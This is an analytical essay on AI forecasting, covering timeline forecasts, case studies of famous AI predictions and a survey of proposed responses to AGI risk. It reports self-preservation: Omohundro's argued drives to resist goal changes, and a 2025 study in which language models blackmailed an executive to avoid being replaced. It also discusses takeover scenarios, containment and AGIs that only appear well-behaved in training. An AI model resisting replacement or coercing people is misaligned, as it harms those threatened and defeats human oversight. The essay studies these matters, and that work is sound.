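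Forecasters then revised their dates again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast on 10 November that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 would probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting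 to evidence that should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

The LEAP panel's long-range views changed much less. LEAP asked the panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important AI would be by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases were small given that AI had beaten some forecasts by years in that period, although high test scores do not necessarily lead to large effects on society.

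In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasts are also about when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. The institute had earlier revised its *Introducing LEAP* after misreporting a similarly framed question.

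These dates are not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's, since a company could replace its AI researchers before machines outperformed professionals in all other fields. But the gap between 2027 and 2050 is too large for definitions to explain easily, especially if automated research would speed up everything else. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that debates about AGI's effects are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technological change works, and only secondarily about the technology. That fits the pattern here fairly well, since two people can accept the same time-horizon measurements and still disagree about whether a steep trend will continue or how long the rest of the economy will take to follow.

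Skill on one kind of forecasting question also doesn't automatically carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI systems that now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another happens. Human forecasters are different from AI systems, but a good record of predicting next year's test scores is similarly weak evidence that someone can predict when AGI will arrive.

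Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a well-designed experiment on forecasts of ten years or more would take at least ten years to produce results. *Long range subjective probability* instead uses questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997, which only became fully scorable in 2022. The questions covered changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, where forecasters could consult a long history of earlier cases. AGI has no such history, and its arrival would give each forecaster only one result. If it came in 2040, that would not show that the LEAP experts had been wrong, since they had given it a reasonable chance of coming by then.

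## What did the five case studies find?

Armstrong and colleagues tested their methods on five famous claims about AI, dating from 1955 to 2008. For each one, they asked whether it had come true and whether a sensible reader at the time should have believed it. People tend to confuse these questions in hindsight, because they come to think that whatever happened was bound to happen. Armstrong and colleagues therefore tried to disregard later events, and they judged each claim by its original text, ignoring its author's later accounts of what he had meant.

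They classified the five cases as follows.

| Case | Type of claim | Methods behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Plan | Expert judgement, outside view |
| Hubert Dreyfus's critique, 1965 | Issues and metastatements | Outside view, non-expert judgement, philosophical arguments |
| John Searle's Chinese room, 1980 | Issues and metastatements, and a scenario | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement |
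| Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | Timelines and scenarios | Expert judgement, causal and non-causal models, indirect philosophical arguments |
| Steve Omohundro's "AI drives", 2008 | Issues and metastatements | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement |

### The Dartmouth proposal

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months of the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College studying artificial intelligence. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a "significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer.

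Armstrong and colleagues considered the Dartmouth proposal's prediction about as credible as a claim about AI could have been in 1955. John McCarthy was a mathematician who had studied thought processes, and Marvin Minsky had worked extensively with neural nets. Nathaniel Rochester had designed the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory. They knew from experience what computers could and couldn't do. The proposal also divided the problem into parts, acknowledged that exhaustive search was inefficient, and included simple models of some of the difficulties.

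The proposal doesn't explain why its writers were so confident, but the 2014 paper suggests a reason. The writers had often turned a complicated problem into a simple model and then into a working machine, and AI looked like another problem of that kind. Computers could already do calculations that only very skilled people could manage, so understanding an English sentence, which a child can do, didn't seem much harder. Nobody had yet noticed what researchers now call Moravec's paradox, that the things people find easy are often the hardest for computers.

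There were some warning signs. Philosophers had long pointed out how subtle the human mind is, and the IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. But judged by the knowledge of its time, the proposal's only real fault, in the authors' view, was that it needed more humility and more qualifiers.

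They still called its predictions "very wrong", because the tasks were much harder than the organisers claimed and remained unfinished in 2014. They concluded that everyday human concepts are a poor guide to how hard something is to program. Someone who understands a concept informally and can formally model a little of it may easily assume that the rest will follow.

The lesson seems right, but the verdict is harsher than the text of the proposal justifies. Read literally, the proposal may not contain the failed prediction it is famous for. Its conjecture was about what is possible in principle and had no date. For the summer, it promised an advance on one or more problems, and the 2014 paper does not examine whether the group made one.

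Machines can now use language, so the list of unfinished tasks is also out of date. Developers achieved this by precisely describing a way of learning, rather than English itself, and the models learned the language from huge amounts of text. This fits the Dartmouth conjecture's claim about learning and supports the warning about trying to formalise everyday concepts directly.

### Dreyfus's critique

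Ten years after the proposal, Dreyfus (1965) argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers were on the wrong track. He thought that analysing intelligent behaviour in terms a digital computer could use left out three human abilities: keeping a vague awareness of the background, separating the essential from the incidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that two of them did not require these abilities. He expected progress on the other two to have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

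Armstrong and colleagues found much of Dreyfus's critique of AI "astoundingly prescient". He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that decent chess computers were a long way off. He also identified a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues thought his reasoning was often right too, for instance about why computers would struggle with ambiguous language.

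He took this too far when he suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and concluded that nobody could yet do anything that led directly to intelligent machines. By 2014, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of ambiguous clues.

The authors thought readers in 1965 would have had good reasons to dismiss Dreyfus, a philosopher contradicting the experts with little but his own judgement. Yet he did better than the Dartmouth group. Outsiders are usually wrong, and the authors concluded that it is very hard to tell in advance which ones are right. They thought AI researchers should at least have allowed for the possibility that Dreyfus was right and watched whether the cycle continued. They also took the case as evidence that philosophers can contribute useful ideas to AI.

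Dreyfus was less of an outsider than this suggests. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its new AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The 2014 paper treats him as a non-expert but describes him as seeming very knowledgeable about the field. A reader in 1965 could reasonably have given him some credit for having been hired to study AI.

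AI researchers received Dreyfus badly. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One chapter, headed "Liars?", discusses whether Simon had hidden the field's difficulties. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom the 2014 paper quotes, thought that researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's points much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive.

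Progress since 2014 has supported one half of Dreyfus's argument and weakened the other. Dreyfus saw stagnation in games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and Wollowski (2024) claims that neural networks now outperform humans in all of these except problem solving. *Alchemy and AI*, where he makes this claim, is a set of lecture slides and not a measurement, and the claim about translation is debatable. The 2026 mathematics results that Todd described make even the exception for problem solving look doubtful.

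Dreyfus was right that programs built from explicit rules were missing something, since the systems that now cope with ambiguity learned to do so from examples. But these systems run on digital computers, and he had said that progress would need "non-digital automata". Neural networks are loosely inspired by the brain, but they are ordinary software, so it seems too generous to count them as the different sort of computer he meant.

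### Searle's Chinese room

Searle imagined a computer program that could converse in Chinese as well as a person. He then imagined himself locked in a room with the program's instructions on paper. By following them, he could produce the same answers without understanding any Chinese, and the room would contain nobody else who understood it. He concluded that a computer running the program wouldn't understand Chinese either.

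Armstrong and colleagues identified four assumptions behind this:

- the room preserves whatever matters about the program;
- intuitions about the room therefore apply to algorithms in general;
- the intuition that the room only manipulates symbols, without understanding them, is correct;
- the intuition that people do understand what they say is also correct.

Philosophers disagree about arguments like Searle's, so readers can't accept his conclusion just because he was an expert. He also said clearly that his argument set no limit on what a machine could do, so it seems useless as a forecast. The authors therefore looked for predictions in the intuitions around the argument, as they had done with Lucas.

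They extracted three predictions. The first was that philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI. The second was that researchers in "Good Old-Fashioned AI" (GOFAI), which relied on logic and symbols, would fail if they mistook a program's use of symbols for understanding. For example, SHRDLU, a well-known GOFAI program, could respond sensibly to a request to pick up a big red block, but having words such as "red" and "block" in its vocabulary gave it no general grasp of what they mean.

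The third prediction involves two teams, each trying to build a machine that can pass the Turing test. One writes ordinary software, and the other builds its machine from brain-like parts. If Searle is right, only the second team's machine could understand anything. Faking understanding is presumably harder than having it, so the second team should be more likely to win.

The authors judged the first two predictions correct, because the field had moved away from GOFAI, and thought it was too early to judge the third. The verdict on the first is hard to accept. GOFAI's decline shows that it was missing something, but not that philosophy helped anyone find what it was. Earlier in the same case study, the authors had written that the decline didn't vindicate Searle's approach. The prediction is also only that philosophical progress "may" help, which makes it hard to disprove.

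The third is now easier to judge, but the answer depends on what counts as brain-like. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model told to act like a particular kind of person. The judges took the model for the human 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 is a neural network, so someone who counts simulated neurons as brain-like parts could say that the second team won. But Searle denied that running the right program is enough for understanding, so by his standard GPT-4.5 belongs to the first team and the prediction failed.

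### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's predictions are the only one of the five cases with a measured track record. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues counted him as an expert on computing, since he had worked on speech and text recognition. But his "Law of Accelerating Returns", which covered evolution as well as technology, failed their counterfactual resiliency check because a meteor impact or a worse Black Death could have shifted its dates. They found no evolutionary biologist who endorsed the law, and decided it was best read as a literary device. Applied only to computing, though, it held up about as well as Moore's law.

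To test the predictions for 2009, Armstrong divided them into 172 statements. He first rated ten chosen at random, and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. *Assessing Kurzweil*, one of two LessWrong posts about the test, records that 18 people signed up and nine submitted ratings. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. One person rated all 172, and the fewest anyone rated was ten.

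Under the instructions, a statement counted as true if it was true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years. The assessors had to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have gained from it. They were not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt or mark down obvious ones, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

The nine volunteers made 531 assessments:

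| Rating | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The paper gives the combined share of true and weakly true ratings as 42%, although the raw counts come to 43%. Giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point, so the person who rated everything did not skew them.

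A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false over 204 assessments. The authors trusted this result less because the volunteers could choose which statements to rate and the test was not blind. The main test wasn't blind either, since its instructions named Kurzweil. A commenter on an earlier post, *Kurzweil's predictions*, had suggested using raters who didn't know whose predictions they were judging. He also suggested showing some raters the opposite of each prediction, which would have measured how far raters accept whatever they are shown. He suspected that the shares who agreed with a statement and with its opposite would add up to more than 100%.

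Kurzweil gave himself much higher marks. John Rennie reported Kurzweil's first score, 102 out of 108, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil called 89 predictions entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he had raised the number of predictions to 147. He counted 127 as correct (115 entirely and 12 essentially), 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

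Most of the difference seems to come from how Kurzweil read his own words. He had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He defended his prediction that displays would project images directly onto the eye by pointing out that he had never said such displays would be common. Rennie found it hard to reconcile these lawyerly readings with Kurzweil's complaint that his critics took him too literally.

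How people divide the book into predictions also matters, since the same text produced 108, 147 and 172 of them. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the results post, one assessor said he had marked false the claim that intelligent roads were in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and marked true the next claim, that local roads were still mostly conventional. Someone who predicts an ambitious change and then adds that most things will stay the same can get half marks this way. Many of the statements also depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

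Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless called 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. They admitted that this was a subjective impression, and nobody had calculated how many an ordinary well-informed person would have got right. They thought the successes supported Kurzweil's model of steady exponential trends in computing, but his self-assessment suggested that he didn't learn from his mistakes, so they recommended paying more attention to his model than to his judgement.

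Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. They rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on 10%. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. The two statements the volunteers judged most accurate were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major issue despite strong encryption.

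These results seem to weaken the advice to trust Kurzweil's model. A reader who reviewed the 2019 list thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. If so, many of his best predictions weren't simply extensions of a hardware trend, and he may deserve more credit for judgement than the 2014 paper gave him.

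Other people have graded Kurzweil very differently. The programmer Dan Luu used a list of predictions from Wikipedia instead of Armstrong's statements and found 7% of them accurate. Holden Karnofsky, in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), relied on Armstrong's two tests and placed Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

The authors also extracted two predictions from the book's conversations with Molly, a fictional woman of the future. The first was that people would perceive feelings in machines very different from themselves. The authors thought this was very likely, since people had believed that even the simple chatbots of the 1960s were sentient. The second was that social ties would hold a society of people and AIs together. The authors were much less sure of this, because an AI's mind might be too alien for human social pressure to work on it.

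### Omohundro's AI drives

Omohundro argued that an AI could develop dangerous "drives" that nobody programmed into it. His example was a superintelligent computer whose only goal is to play good chess. It would have reasons to improve itself, protect itself, stop anyone from changing its goal, and acquire more resources, because these would help it win.

Armstrong and colleagues considered it "nearly certainly true" that AIs of many ordinary designs could develop such drives, since each step makes the AI better at what it was already trying to do. They distinguished this from the stronger claim that such AIs would very probably develop them, which needs further assumptions.

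They tested the stronger claim on people. If an AI could have any motivation that a human could have, people should have the same drives. Some do, but many people turn down powerful careers, and few work hard at becoming more rational. Anyone who holds the stronger claim must therefore believe either that AIs would differ from these people or that these people would change if they became superintelligent. Both are possible, but the authors found no real evidence for either in Omohundro's paper.

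He also expected AIs to turn themselves into "expected utility maximisers", agents that give every outcome a numerical value and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. An agent that doesn't behave this way can be open to exploitation. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and be willing to pay a penny for any swap it likes. If it starts with apples, it will pay a penny for cherries, another for bananas and a third to get the apples back, losing three pence to end up with what it had at the start.

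The authors gave several reasons why an AI might not change itself to avoid this:

- Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computing power, so it could get only part of the benefit.
- A maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, so an AI that didn't fully understand its own values might think the change too risky.
- People are exploitable in theory but rarely lose money over and over in the same way, and an AI might manage equally well.
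- A group of agents might agree not to become maximisers, for the sake of getting along.

The pressure would be much stronger in a competitive environment, where others would exploit any weakness. Even then, the drives would be dangerous only if the AI were willing to harm people to satisfy them. The authors thought such willingness more plausible in AIs with simple goals than in those with goals as complicated as human morality.

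They concluded that Omohundro's argument works better as a warning than as a forecast. They compared it to supply and demand curves, which are useful even though people don't behave exactly as the curves imply. An AI's designer could explain how the AI differs from Omohundro's simplified agent, and whether the difference makes it safer.

They drew some further support from the fact that critics had often proposed "easy" ways to remove the danger that turned out to have flaws. This is weak evidence, because they report that the people who found the flaws believed in the danger. But it is a reason to examine an easy solution carefully before relying on it.

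In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported giving 16 language models from several companies harmless jobs at fictional firms, with access to email. When a model learned that the firm was going to replace it, it sometimes blackmailed the executive responsible. This supports the weaker claim, since nobody had told the models to protect themselves. It supports the stronger claim much less, because the researchers had designed the situations to bring out such behaviour. The models had also learned from human writing, which includes plenty of blackmail and stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so they may have been imitating that writing instead of reasoning from their goals as Omohundro's chess computer does.

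### What can five hand-picked cases establish?

The authors chose these five predictions because they were famous, and predictions don't become famous at random. In the LessWrong comments on the preprint, under Armstrong's *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a reader pointed out that people remember outsiders who make extraordinary claims and turn out to be right, and groups of experts who are spectacularly wrong. The reader added that hardly anyone would have heard of a group of experts who met in the 1960s and made cautious forecasts. Someone replied that this was a "very valid point", but that polls at conferences, where fame plays no part, also seemed to show overconfidence.

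This is a serious problem for the comparison between Dartmouth and Dreyfus, because experts being wrong and outsiders being right are the kinds of case that tend to become famous. The five cases therefore can't show how often either happens. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a better way to choose cases. Karnofsky had a research group score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for being right about the future. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. These scores still can't settle how good forecasters are in general, since someone has to judge how difficult the predictions were.

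The paper's general conclusions also go further than its cases support. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that all the predictors were overconfident and that predictions based on models were better than those based only on expert intuition. The charge of overconfidence is fair for Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil. But no test could show whether Searle was too confident about understanding, and in 2014 there was no outcome to check Omohundro's claims against. The conclusion about models depends mostly on Kurzweil, the only one of the five with a quantitative model, and on psychological research about experts.

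The verdicts also largely reflect one person's reading. When Armstrong announced the published article, a co-author who had helped classify the database replied that he hadn't had much to do with the writing. No second team seems to have judged the five texts independently, as the volunteers did with Kurzweil's statements.

Even as a single case, Dartmouth is a good counterexample to the idea that the right credentials make a forecast reliable. It is also a problem for the authors' advice to prefer experts who get feedback and break problems into parts, because the Dartmouth group had done both, getting its feedback from real machines. The authors accept that such signs provide "only weak evidence" of whether a prediction will come true.

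## How did the survey of responses sort the proposals, and what could society do?

People have to decide whether and how to prepare for AGI even if nobody can say when it will arrive. Sotala and Yampolskiy addressed this decision in their survey of responses, following each group of proposals with a passage headed "our view".

### What went into the survey

The journal version of the survey lists 314 references, including journal articles, academic books, conference papers, popular books, blog posts and unpublished manuscripts. The number of separate works is slightly lower, because some entries are whole essay collections whose chapters are also listed separately. The oldest entry is an 1863 newspaper article by the novelist Samuel Butler, and another is a short story by Isaac Asimov.

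Sotala and Yampolskiy evidently cared more about whether someone had made a proposal than about where it had appeared. That was sensible in a field with so few academic outlets. But in a numbered list, a blog post looks much like a peer-reviewed article, so a citation in the survey doesn't show that anyone had checked the idea.

The survey distinguishes researchers in "machine ethics", who mostly studied moral decisions by existing, narrow systems, from a smaller community that studied the ethics of advanced AGIs. It draws on machine ethics only where that work seemed relevant to AGI. It also omits most work on military robots, because making a system safe for the battlefield is a narrow special case.

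### The argument for risk

The gradual route to catastrophe starts with firms automating tasks when a machine costs less than a salary. A narrow system often needs major changes to do a new task, whereas an AGI could learn many tasks without them. As firms automate the easier work, the remaining work increasingly requires flexibility, so the incentive to build AGI grows. Eventually it makes economic sense to automate nearly every job.

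The sudden route has three versions, which could occur together. In a "hardware overhang", computers become powerful enough for AGI before anyone has written the software, so thousands or millions of copies of the first working program can run immediately. In a "speed explosion", AGIs design ever faster hardware, and in an "intelligence explosion", they design ever more intelligent successors.

The survey cites two estimates of the brain's capacity, Moravec's of 10¹⁴ operations per second and Bostrom's of around 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 performed 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that nobody can reliably convert one unit into the other. If the units are treated as equivalent, the machine had a hundred times the brain's capacity on Moravec's estimate and a tenth of it on Bostrom's, so whether an overhang already existed depended on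 which estimate one accepted.

J. Storrs Hall, a writer on machine ethics, objected to the idea of a lone machine improving itself. He argued that an AGI would do better to concentrate on what it was good at and trade for the rest, as people and firms do. But he thought a community of AGIs trading with one another could still improve rapidly and leave humans behind.

Powerful machines would be much less worrying if they shared human values. The survey argues that this is hard to arrange because human values are too complex for any existing moral theory to capture. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. Leaving out a single value could also be disastrous. Yudkowsky's example is an AGI that doesn't value novelty and fills the solar system with minds that repeat one very pleasant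 experience forever.

The economic part of the argument is the strongest, since it requires only that firms keep buying cheaper labour. But it shows only that people would become dependent on AGIs, not that the AGIs would harm them. Both routes lead to catastrophe only if the claim about values is true. The survey relies heavily on Yudkowsky and others connected with the Singularity Institute for that claim.

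### Soft and hard takeoff

Many of the proposals depend on how quickly AGIs would become powerful. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with them and correcting mistakes. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. The survey takes these terms from Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel, who had defined a hard takeoff as lasting months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy lengthened the period because even a few years might be too short for society to react.

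A takeoff could also begin softly and then become hard. Suppose AGI development needs some human work, done at a fixed speed, and machines do everything else almost instantly. If people do half the work, development goes twice as fast as it would with people alone. If they do 1%, it goes a hundred times as fast. The early gains look manageable, and most of the acceleration comes at the end. The survey says that going from 50% to 1% could make development "ninety-nine times faster", but on these assumptions that step makes it only fifty times as fast. The larger figure seems to be relative to development by people alone.

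A hard takeoff leaves the least time for corrections. A soft takeoff might be just as bad, because many AGIs could compete, and those that did not have to respect human values could have an advantage. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore wanted responses that would work in either case.

### Why some safe AGIs are not enough

They also say people often forget that a solution must ensure that most AGIs, and perhaps "nearly all" of them, are either safe from the start or unable to do much harm. Even if twenty developers each have an independent 95% chance of making their AGI safe, the chance that all twenty AGIs are safe is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

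The legal scholar John McGinnis proposed that governments fund research into safe AGI instead of trying to regulate AGI development. Even if a funded team built an AGI that respects human values, another team could ignore the research and release a dangerous one. McGinnis's proposal meets the requirement only if nearly all developers adopt the safe design, or if the safe AGI becomes powerful enough to restrain the others.

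Sotala and Yampolskiy broadly agree with those who see safety research as the primary solution. They seem to rely partly on a safe AGI being able to restrain other AGIs, since they argue that the right design could lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff. This large assumption needs more defence than they give it.

### Three kinds of response

The survey sorts proposals by where they act:

- Societal proposals act through law, institutions, research policy or changes to people themselves.
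- External constraints limit what an AGI can do from outside, for example by cutting it off from the internet.
- Internal constraints make an AGI safe, or easier to control, through its design and goals.

Two of these names are older than the survey. In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers divided constraints on AI into internal ones, which concern its structure, and external ones, which concern its relations with people. He largely set aside how to impose them in practice. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) tried to formalise an external constraint that Chalmers had discussed: keeping an AI in an environment from which nothing can leak out.

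Yampolskiy had also reviewed the field before, in *What to do with the singularity paradox?*, which evaluated ideas from philosophy, mathematics, economics, computer science and robotics. His "paradox" was that people fear superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense. The abstract of *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* already had the three-way division in November 2012, but in plainer words, such as constraining AGIs "from the outside" and making them "inherently safe".

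Sotala and Yampolskiy most likely took Chalmers's pair of terms and added a heading for everything society could do. This is an inference, because they cite his paper on other points but not where they introduce the division. Both Chalmers and the survey put an AI that only answers questions under internal constraints, even though it could plausibly count as externally constrained, which supports the inference.

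The three categories can be combined. A government that funds safety research uses a societal measure to obtain an internal constraint, and a law might require developers to use external constraints. The division is most useful for identifying who would have to act, and less useful for choosing between proposals.

### Do nothing

The survey begins its societal proposals with the option of doing nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that ignoring the risk completely requires confidence in at least one of four claims:

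- AGI is very remote.
- AGI would pose no major risk.
- Nobody can do much effective work on the problem yet.
- It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord defended the first claim by arguing that belief in AGI this century is based on faith rather than science. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann added that people should not waste scarce ethical concern on unlikely futures. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that experts disagree too much, and get too little feedback, for anyone to be sure whether AGI is near or far. This part of their case still holds after Grace's correction of the 2012 paper, because it does not depend on experts and non-experts making the same predictions.

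Sotala and Yampolskiy also compared AGI with asteroid impacts, which people generally think worth studying. Many models predict at most one civilisation-threatening impact every 500,000 years, though some allow for one every 100,000 years. Even the higher rate gives only about a 0.1% chance of an impact in a century. They thought AGI was considerably more likely than that to be developed within a century, with a reasonable chance of a hard takeoff afterwards.

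The comparison is slightly unfair, because an asteroid impact is already a disaster and the arrival of AGI is not. A fairer comparison requires multiplying several probabilities. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century, a hard takeoff a 10% chance if it does, and a catastrophe a 5% chance if there is a hard takeoff. The risk of catastrophe by this route is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%, the same as for the asteroid. So a person can be quite sceptical at every step and still end up with a risk that deserves some study. However, researchers can estimate impact rates from physical evidence, and these three probabilities are guesses. The comparison supports the survey's modest conclusion that the topic is worth studying, but it isn't a basis for deciding how much effort to spend.

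Others accepted that AGI might come but denied that it would be dangerous. Blay Whitby, who wrote on the ethics of AI, observed that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority. The physicist David Deutsch argued that superintelligence is impossible, because human minds are already universal reasoners and a computer could at best speed up some of the work. The survey answers that AGIs would not need a superior kind of intelligence to be dangerous, because they could copy themselves, coordinate better than people, and think faster. This is a good reply to Deutsch, whose argument still allows for a million fast machines of human ability, but a weaker one to Whitby, who doubted that ability automatically brings power.

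Sotala and Yampolskiy considered whether it was too early to act. They pointed out that research might show whole classes of AGI design to be unsafe, and that it would be better to learn this before people had invested heavily in those designs.

The philosopher Eric Dietrich and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis defended the fourth claim. Dietrich thought human extinction would not matter if machines carried on only the good parts of humanity. De Garis thought the inhabitants of one planet hardly matter on a cosmic scale and that more intelligent beings should replace them. In reply, the survey cites Bostrom's point that a highly intelligent civilisation might lack consciousness, or anything resembling humour, love or art. It also argues that future beings could improve on humanity without anyone alive today having to die.

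### Integrate AGIs with society

Hanson thought people should worry less about what AGIs want and more about whether they obey the law. If AGIs got what they wanted through voluntary exchange and respected property, humans could live on their accumulated wealth. The economist James Miller compared this to retirement, where younger people could band together and seize the savings of the old but don't.

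A common economic argument also suggests that AGIs would rather trade with people than harm them. By the principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by concentrating on some tasks and buying the rest from others. But the principle doesn't guarantee the weaker partner a wage it can live on. The survey cites the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

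Property law might not protect people either, since a much cleverer AGI could persuade them to give up nearly everything in a series of legal deals. It might also stop obeying the law once people could no longer threaten it.

Kurzweil hoped instead that AGIs would absorb good values from a society that had them. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that upbringing works only on minds disposed to respond to it. They cite a review which found that therapy for psychopaths is ineffective and may make them more dangerous, because they use their improved social skills to manipulate others. Another review they mention is more optimistic. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that human psychology is a poor guide to AGI, but the example shows why an AGI that behaves well during training may not have adopted the values it was taught.

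Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy concluded that integrating AGIs into society would require strong enforcement against those with bad values. They thought people and narrow AI could not provide this in the long run, so society would need safe AGIs to do it. Integration would also require a soft takeoff, because a hard one would be over before institutions could adapt. They therefore preferred to focus on creating safe AGIs. Anders Sandberg had argued that legal and economic controls would be inadequate alone but would make a broader strategy more robust, and the survey's objections do not refute this.

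### Regulate research

Several writers wanted experts to review dangerous research before it went ahead. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) called for a new science of safety engineering based on what humans value. According to the survey, they also proposed boards like those that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. A board could supervise AGI research, restrict it or ban it completely, and would encourage work on safety. Yampolskiy also co-wrote the survey, so he was helping to evaluate one of his own proposals.

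The American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board with the power to forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought Grant Wilson's proposal for an international treaty was possibly the most detailed. Under the treaty, a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If they found that there was, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily.

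Another approach is to change the order in which discoveries are made. Under "differential intellectual progress", governments and funders would try to advance safety research faster than AI's abilities. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would fund promising safety work and drop teams that made little progress, as a venture capitalist does.

It can be hard to tell which kinds of progress to speed up. Better networks might give a dangerous AGI more machines to take over, or they might be more resilient to attack. Building AGI early could be reckless because nobody knows which designs are safe, or prudent because primitive tools and hardware would keep progress slow.

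All of these rules would have to apply worldwide, since a single country that refused to cooperate could cause a catastrophe. Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote several papers for the Singularity Institute, thought that AI might help. Machines could analyse surveillance data. They could also inspect another country's facilities and report only treaty violations, so states could grant full access without giving away their secrets.

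The survey devotes much more space to the obstacles than to the proposals. AGI could bring such large military and economic advantages that if one country held back, others might hurry to build it. Several authors thought AGI would be much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. Miller feared that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike. Goertzel and Joel Pitt doubted that anyone could draw a legal line between AGI and narrow AI. They thought governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that made it obvious AGI was possible. They also thought full AGI might then arrive before negotiators could finish a treaty.

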